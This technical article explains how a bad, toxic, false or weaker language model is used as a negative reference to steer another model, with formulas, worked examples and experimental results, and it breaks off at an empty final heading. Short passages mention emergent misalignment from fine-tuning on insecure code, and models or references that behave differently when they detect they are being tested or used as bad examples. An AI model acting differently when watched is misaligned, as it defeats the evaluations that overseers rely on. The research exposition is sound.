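# Deliberately bad or misaligned models as negative references

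## What it means to steer a model away from a bad one

A negative reference is a model, or a set of outputs from a model, that a method pushes another model, called the target model, away from in order to improve the target's behaviour. Researchers use negative references to make language models less toxic, less repetitive, less prone to false statements and sometimes more capable. The reference may be a model trained on abusive comments, or a smaller, less capable model from the same family as the target. The method needs a sample of bad behaviour and a way to move the target in the opposite direction, but not a full description of good behaviour.

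Steering a model away from a bad one works only as long as moving away from the bad model's behavior roughly means moving toward good behavior. Models change when people retrain them, the target model changes as it improves, and a model can behave differently in different settings. A deliberately bad model may therefore not be a stable reference.

### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score, called a logit, can be any real number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits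 are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The system then picks a token, usually by a random draw with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all four leaves the probabilities unchanged. Since the probabilities must sum to one, lowering one token's logit raises the probability of every other token. If the logit of "all" drops by 1, to 0.2, its probability falls to 0.23 and that of "the" rises to 0.46, even though the logit of "the" stays the same. Subtracting a bad model's predictions lowers the logits of the tokens that the bad model rates as likely, which makes the other tokens more probable.

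A model computes its logits using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the weights on an enormous body of text so that each actual next token becomes more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The method is the same whatever the texts are, so training on helpful answers makes the model more helpful, and training on abusive comments makes it more abusive.

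Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The best-known simple version is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The "reference policy" in the DPO formula is normally the target model as it was before tuning, and the formula penalises moving far from it. A negative reference is instead a model to move away from. In preference tuning, it is whatever model wrote the rejected answers.

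### Why a bad model is easier to make than a good one

In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) drew about 160,000 toxic comments from public comments that human annotators had rated, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators marked it so. By contrast, they consider a language model truly free of social biases impossible to obtain. Because large datasets may be hard to gather for other kinds of harm, they also tried a small one. Fine-tuning on about 650 comments for three minutes on a single graphics processor still produced a bad model that was useful for steering.

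A merely weak model is even easier to obtain, because developers already publish models in several sizes. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) use size as a stand-in for quality when they build training pairs. They label the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, without a judge checking either. The labels are noisy, because the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer.

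Narrow training data can also cause broad misbehaviour. *TAME* (2026) credits Betley and colleagues (2025) with finding that fine-tuning on insecure code can lead to harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the same code appeared in a benign educational setting, so flawed content alone does not explain it. Turner and colleagues later released model organisms fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give an unwanted trait in order to study it.

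Bad models can still produce a large share of acceptable text. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on highly toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misalignment in 27.7% of judged outputs from a 14-billion-parameter model with emergent misalignment. The two tests measure different things, so these percentages are not directly comparable.

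A bad model may sometimes give an acceptable answer, and how much that matters depends on what a method uses from the model. If the answer becomes the rejected half of a training pair, that pair can teach the target model the wrong lesson. Methods that use next-token probabilities are less affected, because the probabilities can favor a trait that the finished sentence never shows. In a toy example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", and the toxic model gives "her" a higher probability than "his" as the next word, which is already a usable signal.

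### Where the subtraction happens

The most direct way to steer a model is to adjust its predictions during generation. The target and the reference both process the text so far, and the method adjusts the target's logits by a difference between models' logits, multiplied by a contrast strength α. This requires access only to output scores. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 without access to its weights, using a commercial interface that showed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The method requires running at least one extra model for every token generated.

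A bad model's weights can also be used to edit another model, after which the bad model is no longer needed. Ilharco and colleagues subtract a model's original weights from its weights after fine-tuning and call the result a task vector. If the fine-tuning was on toxic text, subtracting the task vector from the original model moves it in the direction opposite to toxicity. Both models need the same architecture. Generation with the edited model takes no more compute than before.

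A similar operation works on activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes while it processes text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, each of which is the average activation on text that shows a trait minus the average on text that does not. Adding the vector with a negative coefficient suppresses the trait. This method does not require a separate bad model, because instructing the target model to misbehave can make it show the trait.

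The remaining place to use the reference is in the training data. The reference generates the rejected answers and is not used again. Preference tuning then moves the target away from those answers.

The timing of the reference's use affects how stable the steering is. If the reference takes part in generation, a change to either model immediately changes the steering. A task vector or a file of rejected answers is fixed once it is made, so later changes to the reference don't affect it, but it may become less informative as the target model changes.

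### Three sorts of bad model

The arithmetic goes back to *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002), which combined several models by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to one. Each model, or "expert", can then enforce a single constraint. For sentences, one expert might enforce tense agreement and another subject-verb agreement, and a sentence scores well only if every expert assigns it a reasonably high probability. DExperts (Liu and colleagues) added a model whose probabilities divide instead of multiplying, so a token's score falls as the probability that model assigns it rises. A year later, *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) showed that an ordinary small model could fill that role with no extra training. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a dozen later methods in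 the same line, many of which get their bad predictions by altering the target model's input.

An anti-expert is a model fine-tuned to show an unwanted trait. The toxic models of Liu and of Ilharco are examples. The designer can choose the fault, but fine-tuning changes more than the fault. A model trained on abusive web comments, for example, also picks up the style of web comments. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an expert, a model of the wanted behaviour, on non-toxic comments from the same source and steered by the difference between expert and anti-expert, which largely cancels what the two have in common. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, raises a related worry that a negative model may have lost ordinary language competence while acquiring its bias. The difference then mixes the two, and steering cannot separate them.

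An amateur is a negative reference that is merely weaker than the target and whose faults are not deliberate. The simplest example is a smaller model from the same family. The method relies on an observation by Li and colleagues that the usual failures of large models, such as repetition and drifting off topic, are even more common in small ones. Where that holds, the difference between the two models' predictions points away from the failure. But small models also get much of grammar and common sense right, so penalising every token they give a high probability would penalise good text too. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues restrict the choice to tokens that are plausible under the target model.

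The target can also serve as its own amateur by running a second time on damaged input. Wang and colleagues describe versions for models that read images, in which the second run sees a distorted picture or an altered instruction. In context-aware decoding, a method for text, the second run lacks the passage that the question is about. Subtracting the second run's predictions favours whatever the passage contributed. Both runs use the same weights, so they cannot diverge when the target is updated, as separate models can.

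In this case, the difference measures dependence on the input, not quality. Huang gives the example of a passage that contains a wrong date. That date may be the token that loses the most probability when the passage is removed, and the contrast then makes the answer more faithful to the passage but less true.

### What "stable" can mean

A negative reference can be stable in one respect and unstable in another, and the evidence for each comes from different kinds of research.

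A bad reference model with fixed weights will keep producing the same logits for the same text, but it may stop behaving badly if someone trains it further, perhaps to update its knowledge. Its bad behaviour may also fail to carry over to prompts unlike the material that made it bad. On unfamiliar subjects, an anti-expert may behave much like the decent model it came from. The relevant experiments train a misaligned model again on something else and count how often it still misbehaves, or test it on prompts far from its fine-tuning data. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), for example, follows misaligned models through a later round of corrective training.

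Drift is any change that alters the difference between the reference and the target, and it can happen even when the reference stays the same. Suppose a developer improves the target until it no longer repeats itself. The reference is still just as repetitive, but the difference between the two models now reflects other things as well, and a contrast strength that suited the old target may be wrong for the new one. For weights and activations, researchers can check whether the difference still points the same way by measuring the angle between the old and new difference vectors. For predictions, the difference points the same way if it makes the same tokens more or less likely in the same contexts.

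The useful experiments test whether steering still helps with models of other sizes or from other stages of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) does something similar. It builds vectors for traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" at successive checkpoints in a model's training and uses each one to steer the checkpoint it came from. At some checkpoints no vector could be built, because the outputs were incoherent or failed to show the trait. This kind of test can show whether a direction exists at each stage, but finding out whether an old direction still works on a newer model requires applying a vector from one checkpoint to another.

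**Is the badness independent of how the reference is used?** A reference is adaptive if its behaviour depends on how its outputs are used. Li and colleagues mention a harmless example, in which the amateur is a simple table of word sequences that updates as the text grows. The table penalises a phrase because the target has just written it. This discourages repetition without forbidding it, which is the purpose of the design.

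The reference model could also adapt in less welcome ways. If someone retrained it on the target's steered outputs, it would tend to become more like the target, and the difference between them would shrink with each round. A capable reference that could tell from context that its answers would serve as bad examples might answer differently. Some of the evidence on this question comes from experiments in which models behave differently when the context suggests they are being tested. The rest is mathematical and comes from online-learning theory, which studies a learner that takes advice round after round. The theory measures the learner's regret, which is how much more it loses than the best adviser, or the best sequence of advisers, in hindsight. Its guarantees depend on whether the advice was fixed in advance or reacts to the learner's earlier actions.

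## What subtracting a bad model's predictions does, and how errors in it spread

A short formula describes the effect of subtracting a bad model's predictions during generation. The same formula gives the size of the damage when the bad model changes, so we can answer part of the question about stability without running an experiment.

### The two formulas

Let z stand for the target's logits at one step of generation, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's. In DExperts, Liu and colleagues replace the target's logits with z + α(z⁺ − z⁻). After softmax, adding logits multiplies probabilities, subtracting logits divides them, and the factor α becomes an exponent. If P, P⁺ and P⁻ are the three models' probabilities, the steered distribution is proportional to

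P · (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

If the expert gives a token three times the probability that the anti-expert does, the token's probability grows by a factor of 3^α before rescaling, which is 9 when α = 2. The token's probability does not change at this step if both models give it the same probability.

When there is no expert, the target takes the expert's place. Setting z⁺ equal to z turns the logits into (1 + α)z − αz⁻, and the steered distribution becomes proportional to

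P^(1+α) / (P⁻)^α

*Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) uses this second form with an amateur model in place of the anti-expert. As α grows, the ratio P/P⁻ matters more, until the method picks the token with the highest ratio. The original contrastive decoding by Li and colleagues also scored tokens by this ratio.

Unlike the first formula, the second sharpens the target's distribution even when the reference gives every token the same probability. Dividing by the reference then changes nothing, but the numerator is still P^(1+α), which increases the advantage of tokens that were already likely. At α = 1, a token with probability 0.40 goes from 8 times as likely as a token with probability 0.05 to 64 times as likely. Some of the effect of an anti-expert used alone may therefore come from sharpening, which needs no bad model. If the reference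 is identical to the target, the formula returns P unchanged.

### Why the log ratio acts as a reward

Training from human feedback usually relies on a reward, a number that rates each answer. It maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known solution to this problem. If κ is the weight of the penalty, the best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/κ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for an answer's reward gives κ times the logarithm of the ratio of its tuned probability to its starting probability, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this relationship.

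Any pair of models therefore defines the reward for which training would turn the first model into the second. If training starts with the anti-expert and produces the expert, the reward is log(P⁺/P⁻). The first formula multiplies P by e raised to α times this reward. At a single step, the result is exactly the distribution that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty, with weight 1/α, for moving away from the target model. A larger α therefore reduces the penalty.

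Mitchell and colleagues show how a reward computed from one pair of models can improve a third. In their example, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A small fine-tuned model gives high probability to places but doesn't single out the right one. The same small model before fine-tuning gives high probability to a year as well as to places. The reward comes from the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is higher for places than for years. A large model without fine-tuning favours the right city over other places but doesn't reliably answer the question asked. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio produces the right city. Across three model families, this combination achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that a large fine-tuned model shows over a small one, as judged by GPT-4.

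The log ratio rewards every difference between the two models, including unintended ones. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared it with a conventional reward model, which computes a score from the network's internal representation of the answer. They trained both kinds on the same preference data, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The log ratio ranked paraphrased or translated answers less accurately than the conventional model, but did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. The researchers attribute the weakness to the log ratio's dependence on particular tokens. Training that raises one answer's reward may not change the reward of a differently worded answer with the same meaning, or may even lower it. An anti-expert may likewise give a strong signal against abusive words from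 its training data but a weak one against the same insult in politer language.

A log ratio can be informative even when neither model can produce a good answer. Razin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, its log ratio distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, but the model never generated a valid route.

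*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) directly tested whether the log ratio acts as a reward, using 3-billion-parameter models before and after preference tuning. It found a strong linear correlation between the log ratio and the scores of a separately trained reward model. Text scored relatively well with the reward model when the log ratio had at least half the weight in choosing each token, but the score dropped sharply as the weight moved back to ordinary generation.

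The correspondence is exact for one token at a time but only approximate for whole answers. A reward for whole answers would require dividing once by a sum over all possible answers, and there are far too many to compute. Mitchell and colleagues instead divide at every step, by a number that depends on the text so far. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two procedures generally differ in the simple case of raising a model's probabilities to a power, which is what the second formula does when the reference is uniform.

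*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two tokens, a and b, and answers two tokens long. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After a, the next token is a with probability 0.9, while after b it is equally likely to be a or b. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives answers that begin with b a total probability of 0.213. Doing the same one token at a time gives them 0.308, because the first step compares only 0.6 with 0.4 and ignores what follows. Steering by token has the same limitation. It can lower the probability of a word that the bad model favours at this step, but it doesn't account for whether a harmless word leads to something worse.

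### A worked example

Suppose the next token can be helpful, harmful, bland or nonsense, and the target gives these probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05. The method uses an anti-expert alone with α = 1, so each token's score is P²/P⁻. If the anti-expert gives the harmful token 0.70 and the helpful token 0.10, the harmful token scores 0.30²/0.70, or about 0.13, and the helpful token scores 0.40²/0.10, or 1.6. Dividing by the sum of all four scores, about 2.2, gives the harmful token a probability of 0.06.

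| Reference's probabilities (helpful, harmful, bland, nonsense) | Helpful | Harmful | Bland | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Bad reference (0.10, 0.70, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reference retrained to behave well (0.70, 0.10, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Bad reference that almost rules out nonsense (0.10, 0.70, 0.199, 0.001) | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

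The third row uses the same method with a reference that has been retrained to behave well. The harmful token's probability rises to 0.56, almost twice what it is without steering, because the method still pushes away from the token the reference rates more likely, which is now the helpful one. Only experiments can show whether misaligned models revert in this way, but under the formula, a reversion would make harmful output more likely than it is without steering.

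A fixed expert makes this failure milder. Suppose the expert has the same probabilities as the retrained reference, 0.70, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05. With the original bad anti-expert, the first formula cuts the harmful token to about 0.01. If the anti-expert then reverts until it matches the expert, their ratio becomes 1 for every token and the harmful token returns to its original 0.30, so the steering stops working but doesn't reverse.

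The last row shows a different failure. The reference is as harmful as before, but its probability for nonsense has fallen from 0.05 to 0.001. That drop of only 0.049 raises the nonsense score fifty-fold, and the token ends at 0.55. Ratios depend on relative changes, and language models give tiny probabilities to most of their vocabulary.

### What the plausibility constraint does

Li and colleagues observed this failure in a real model. After a prompt about Barack Obama's birth, the token "NetMessage" had the largest log ratio, 10.6, even though its probability was only about 3 in a billion under the large model and 8 in 100 trillion under the small one. They therefore allow only tokens whose probability under the large model is at least β times that of its most likely token, with β = 0.1.

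The rule also protects easy predictions. The tokeniser that Li and colleagues used splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability near 0.99, so the ratio between them is close to 1 and a bad continuation could score higher. With β = 0.1, the rule excludes any token with a probability below 0.099. All the other tokens together have only about 0.01, so "orn" is the only one left and the reference model has no influence.

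In the four-token example, the target's most likely token has a probability of 0.40, so β = 0.1 sets the cutoff at 0.04. The nonsense token has a probability of 0.05 and stays in. Raising β to 0.2 moves the cutoff to 0.08, which removes the nonsense token, and the helpful token's probability is then 0.78.

The same setting doesn't help with the retrained reference. The harmful token passes easily because the target gives it a probability of 0.30. Removing nonsense slightly raises the harmful token's final probability, from 0.56 to 0.58. Only a β above 0.75 would exclude it, but that would leave only the helpful token, so the reference would have no effect. The constraint limits which tokens a faulty reference can promote, but it doesn't affect how the reference ranks the tokens that remain.

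Evidence for stricter filtering is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues tried a gentler filter that keeps unlikely tokens but doesn't apply the ratio to them. When they applied the ratio only to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, factual errors fell from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt. At 90% and 80%, errors rose to about 0.35. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) write in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* that a threshold reduces the problem without solving it, and that a strict one leaves the text with little variety.

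### When the reference's errors cancel and when they add

Subtracting a reference model's predictions helps only if that model makes the same mistakes as the target, but more strongly. *EpiCoDe* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by comparing both models' logits with those of an ideal model. If the target's error on a token is δ and the reference's is δ⁻, subtracting with weight α gives an error of (1 + α)δ − αδ⁻.

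If the reference makes exactly the target's mistakes, but k times as large, the steered error is (1 − α(k − 1)) times the original. With α = 0.5 and k = 2, this halves the error. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the errors don't cancel, and with the same α and an equally inaccurate reference, the typical error grows to about 1.8 times the original.

Real pairs of models fall somewhere in between. If we extend the calculation to them, steering with these values reduces the typical error only if the correlation between the two models' errors is above 0.75. Retraining can therefore make a reference useless, even if it stays just as bad, by making it bad in a different way. Tao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, so they choose a reference close to the target in weight space, which is likely to share the target's mistakes. Their mathematical model treats errors as random noise,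 but an anti-expert's main error is systematic because its makers put it there. The calculation therefore applies best to everything else that fine-tuning changed.

Chang and colleagues describe the same operation as extrapolation. If a token's logit rises with model size, subtracting a small model's prediction continues the trend and estimates what a larger model would predict. They prove that the estimate is exact when logits change linearly with the logarithm of size. In the second formula, the imaginary model's size is the target's size multiplied by (target size / reference size)^α.

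O'Brien and Lewis used a 65-billion-parameter target and a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur. By this calculation, the combination imitates a model of about 430 billion parameters at α = 0.5 and 2.8 trillion at α = 1. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 51.0% without steering, 57.7% at α = 0.25, 56.8% at α = 0.5 and 44.6% at α = 1. Plausibly, the straight-line extrapolation holds for small α and fails as α grows.

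Extrapolation also goes wrong when the small model, the amateur, is already right. Chang and colleagues give the example of a question whose clues clearly point to "bees". The small model already gives "bees" a high probability, and only the large model also gives some probability to "invertebrates". The trend from small to large therefore favours "invertebrates", and the method gives that answer, although many invertebrates don't fit the clues. Differences in training data can cause a similar error. If the small model was trained on different texts and names one politician more often than the large model does, the steered text will name that politician too rarely.

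### How far the output moves when a model drifts

The bounds below are derived here from the two formulas, not taken from a published result. Suppose the reference drifts so that each token's log-probability changes by at most ε. Before rescaling, each token's steered log-score changes by at most αε, because the formula multiplies the reference's log-probability by α. The log of the sum used for rescaling can change by up to the same amount in the opposite direction, so each steered log-probability changes by at most 2αε.

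With α = 2 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 2, or a factor of about 7.4 in probability. Moderate drift can come close to this limit. For example, if an anti-expert gives a harmful token 62% and everything else 38%, and then drifts until those figures are reversed, every log-probability has moved by about 0.5. If steering had held the harmful token at 1%, it would now have about 7%.

The changes can add up over a whole answer. The log-probability of a fixed text of n tokens can move by up to 2αεn, though real drift would rarely shift every token's log-probability in the same direction.

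The closest published result comes from work on faster generation. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) replaced both the target and the amateur with faster approximations. They prove that the log error in the combined prediction, before rescaling, is (1 + α) times the target's log error minus α times the amateur's. In their tests, the combined prediction was closer to the true steered distribution than the approximate target alone at only 32% to 40% of positions.

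In tests on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with ordinary weaker models as references, the signal was often small. The log ratio between target and reference, taken at the token that steering ranked first, was below 1.0 at 81% of positions. At those positions, a drift of 0.5 in the reference would be more than half as large as the signal. A toxic anti-expert may well give a stronger signal at the few words that determine whether the text is toxic.

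Now suppose a model's logits shift by u, where u can be different for each token. Substituting the shift into the formulas gives the change in the steered logits:

| What shifts by u | Anti-expert alone | Expert and anti-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | (1 + α)u | u |
| Only the anti-expert | −αu | −αu |
| All the models | u | u |

An update might raise the target's logit for a newly correct answer by 1. If the anti-expert doesn't get the update, steering with α = 2 and an anti-expert alone turns that into a rise of 3. The odds of the new answer against any unaffected token then grow by a factor of 20, compared with 2.7 from the update alone. Because the anti-expert is out of date, the method treats the update as another way in which the target is better than the bad model, and amplifies it. This helps if the update is correct, but it also amplifies any mistake the update contains.

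Using a frozen expert and a frozen anti-expert avoids the exaggeration because the target appears only once in the first formula. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) uses a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model as the expert and the same model before tuning as the anti-expert, and adds their difference to larger Llama 2 models. Because the pair is fixed, it applies the full correction to every target, even a later one that no longer needs it.

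Updating both models together isn't always neutral either. The original method of Li and colleagues scores the tokens that pass its plausibility constraint only by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, so a shift shared by both models cancels out. An improvement that both models learned then affects only which tokens pass the constraint.

### Why moving away from bad leaves the destination open

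Ruling out a wrong option gives little information about which option is right, unless there are very few options. With two equally likely options, ruling one out identifies the right one and gives ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). With 50,000, roughly the vocabulary size of an early language model, ruling one out gives ln(50,000/49,999), or about 0.00002 nats.

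In *Learning from Complementary Labels*, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on labels of this kind, each naming one digit that a handwritten image did not show. The classifiers were about 95% accurate with three possible digits and about 57% accurate with ten. Some of that fall would occur with ordinary labels too, since ten digits are harder to tell apart than three. But their theory also suggests that these labels help less when there are more classes, because the guaranteed limit on the error loosens. Each label carries little information, but they prove that enough of them lead to the best classifier of the chosen type.

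A negative reference gives a probability for every token, so it provides much more information than a single wrong answer. Suppose the anti-expert in the worked example differs from the target only in how much probability it gives the harmful token. It gives that token 0.70 and divides the other 0.30 among the remaining tokens in the same proportions as the target. Steering with α = 1 then cuts the harmful token to 0.07, almost as low as before. But the helpful token gets only 0.53 and the bland one 0.33, because steering redistributes the probability taken from the harmful token in the target's original proportions.

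Subtracting the original anti-expert's predictions raised the helpful token's probability to 0.73 because the anti-expert gave helpful answers a low probability as well as giving harmful ones a high probability. The probability it gives helpful answers could rise while the probability it gives harmful ones stays the same. The steered model would then be less helpful, but a developer who checked only whether the anti-expert was still harmful would not notice.

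## Experiments that subtract a toxic, false or unsafe model during generation

DExperts, the first study to steer generation with a deliberately bad model, aimed to reduce toxicity. Later studies used reference models trained to state falsehoods, or prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests. Nearly all of these experiments pair one fixed reference with one fixed target, so they show that the method can work but not how long a reference stays useful.

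### Subtracting a toxic model from GPT-2

Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They made the anti-expert by fine-tuning GPT-2 on 160,000 toxic comments, and the expert by fine-tuning it on about 1.4 million non-toxic ones. The prompts were 10,000 harmless sentence openings from web pages. Each system generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. The contrast strength α was 2.

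Liu and colleagues scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic service that rates comments for rudeness and disrespect. Their main measure was the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations counted as toxic. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when a larger language model predicts the text less accurately, and is usually high for unnatural text.

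| What generates the text | Prompts with toxic output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large without steering | 52.0% | 25 |
| The non-toxic expert by itself | 46.4% | 41 |
| GPT-2 steered by the anti-expert alone | 19.1% | 52 |
| GPT-2 steered by expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32 |

The expert, a model trained on clean comments, was almost as toxic as GPT-2 when used alone. Subtracting the anti-expert accounted for most of the drop in toxicity, but it doubled the perplexity and made the text more repetitive. Adding the expert reduced toxicity further and restored most of the lost fluency.

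Human raters saw a smaller difference. Given one steered and one unsteered continuation of the same prompt, they picked the steered one as less toxic only 10% more often than they picked the unsteered one, and found the two equally fluent. The automatic measure shows a larger difference because it counts only the most toxic of 25 continuations. If each continuation has a 3% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one of the 25 is toxic is 53%. Most pairs the raters saw therefore probably contained nothing toxic.

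The reference models could be small and did not have to come from the same family as the target. An expert and anti-expert based on GPT-2 Small reduced the share of prompts with toxic output to 11.8%, although perplexity was higher, at 38. A pair based on GPT-2 Large reduced the share for a version of GPT-3 from 51.5% to 11.1%. Reference models trained on only 650 comments reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. Training on more comments improved the result further.

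### Avoiding negative text does not make text positive

Almost any other continuation is acceptable when the goal is to avoid toxicity. Liu and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which the output had to express a particular sentiment. They fine-tuned one GPT-2 model on about 4,000 positive movie reviews and another on about 4,000 negative ones. They collected 2,500 prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25, and tried to generate positive continuations.

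Subtracting the negative model alone made 4% of the continuations positive. Adding the positive model raised this to 36%. Part of the gap may come from the contrast strength, which was 2.0 without the positive model and 3.2 with it. But a similar gap appeared in the opposite direction, on prompts that almost always led to positive text. Subtracting the positive model alone made 6% of continuations negative, and using both models made 64% negative.

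On neutral prompts, half of GPT-2's continuations were positive without any steering. Subtracting the negative model alone increased this to 61%, and using both models increased it to 94%. A negative reference can therefore shift a target model that is evenly balanced, but it helps little when the target strongly favours the wrong kind of text. By itself, the positive model made 44% of continuations positive on the difficult prompts, but it tended to turn every text into a movie review because it was trained on movie reviews.

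### Models trained to state falsehoods

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) introduced induce-then-contrast decoding (ICD) in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* to make a model's answers more accurate. They fine-tuned a model on 10,000 false answers to questions and subtracted its predictions from those of a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Both models belong to Llama 2, an open model family that Meta released in 2023.

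They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about which people often hold false beliefs. The strictest of its three standard scores counts how often a model gives the best answer a higher probability than any false one. Zhang, Cui and colleagues tried several references with the same target:

| Reference subtracted from the chat model | Best answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| None | 37.6% |
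| The chat model itself, with a prompt to make things up | 37.9% |
| Ordinary Llama 2 before chat training | 41.8% |
| A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on falsehoods | 43.0% |
| A 7-billion-parameter model trained on falsehoods | 46.3% |

Subtracting the ordinary Llama 2 model, which nobody had trained to state falsehoods, gave almost half of the full improvement. Some of the benefit therefore comes from what chat training added to the target, not from the reference's false answers. Subtracting a model that is merely smaller can lower the target's score. When Zhang, Cui and colleagues subtracted the 7-billion-parameter chat model from the 13-billion-parameter one, the larger model's score fell from 37.8% to 28.2%.

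The format of the false training material mattered less. Subtracting a reference trained on false summaries raised the score to 45.2%, and subtracting one trained on false statements in dialogue raised it to 46.2%, so the fault learned from those formats carried over to answering questions.

The improvement was smaller when the model had to write its own text. Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested this with biographies, training the reference model on 3,500 false ones written by ChatGPT. The share of correct claims rose from 63.8% to 66.3% on FActScore, which splits a biography into single claims and checks each one. GPT-4 compared steered and unsteered biographies on 80 topics and judged the steered one more factual for 32 and less factual for 17. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 46.4% to 46.0%, and scores for scientific reasoning and following instructions rose slightly.

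A model trained on a set of false answers may learn only the kinds of mistake in that set. To avoid this, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, started from 9,196 true sentences. They trained a model normally on most of each sentence but pushed it away from the tokens that gave the correct answer, so it could make any mistake that fitted the sentence. They also stopped later tokens from drawing on those tokens during training, to keep the rest of the sentence coherent.

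The share of correct claims in biographies rose to 68.1%, compared with 66.3% for ICD. On TruthfulQA, the method ranked the best answer first for 41.9% of questions. Guo and colleagues measured 40.5% for ICD, but ICD's developers had reported 46.3%, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is better on this measure. Guo and colleagues report no test of whether the method reduces general ability.

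Their most informative experiment varied how strongly training pushed the reference model away from correct answers. The average of the three TruthfulQA scores was 40.1 without steering, 49.8 when steering used a reference trained without this push, and 53.2 at the best setting. About three quarters of the gain therefore did not depend on training the reference to avoid correct answers.

At the highest setting, the average fell back to 50.4. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the reference becoming incoherent, so that its mistakes no longer resembled the target's. That explanation is uncertain because their printed formula doesn't match their description. As printed, a higher setting trains the model towards the correct tokens rather than away from them. At zero, both the formula and the description give no push away from the facts. Removing the plausibility constraint lowered the average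 by 1.5 points, a small drop compared with the total gain.

A bad copy can be made without training on bad text. In *HICD*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025) made one by damaging some of a model's attention heads, the components that set how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. They used examples of right and wrong answers to find the heads that mattered most for a task, then forced those heads in the copy to give every earlier token equal weight. This made the copy use the text it was reading less selectively.

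Subtracting this copy helped most on tasks that depend on reading a passage. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 84.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sentence that comes next, and from 43.4% to 46.7% on high-school reading comprehension. An automatic score for the factual consistency of summaries rose from 47.2 to 61.3, while the summaries' similarity to human-written ones changed little.

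Knowledge questions gave mixed results. With Llama 2, the share of TruthfulQA questions with the best answer ranked first fell from 28.5% to 24.0%, even though the total probability on true answers rose. With the original Llama model, a copy prompted to make things up was the better reference for TruthfulQA (28.0% vs. 25.5%) but the worse one for HellaSwag (80.3% vs. 84.2%). Steering seems to work better when the reference has the same fault that the researcher wants to remove. A copy that reads badly helps improve reading, but it does not necessarily help identify false beliefs.

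### Contrasting safe and harmful prompts

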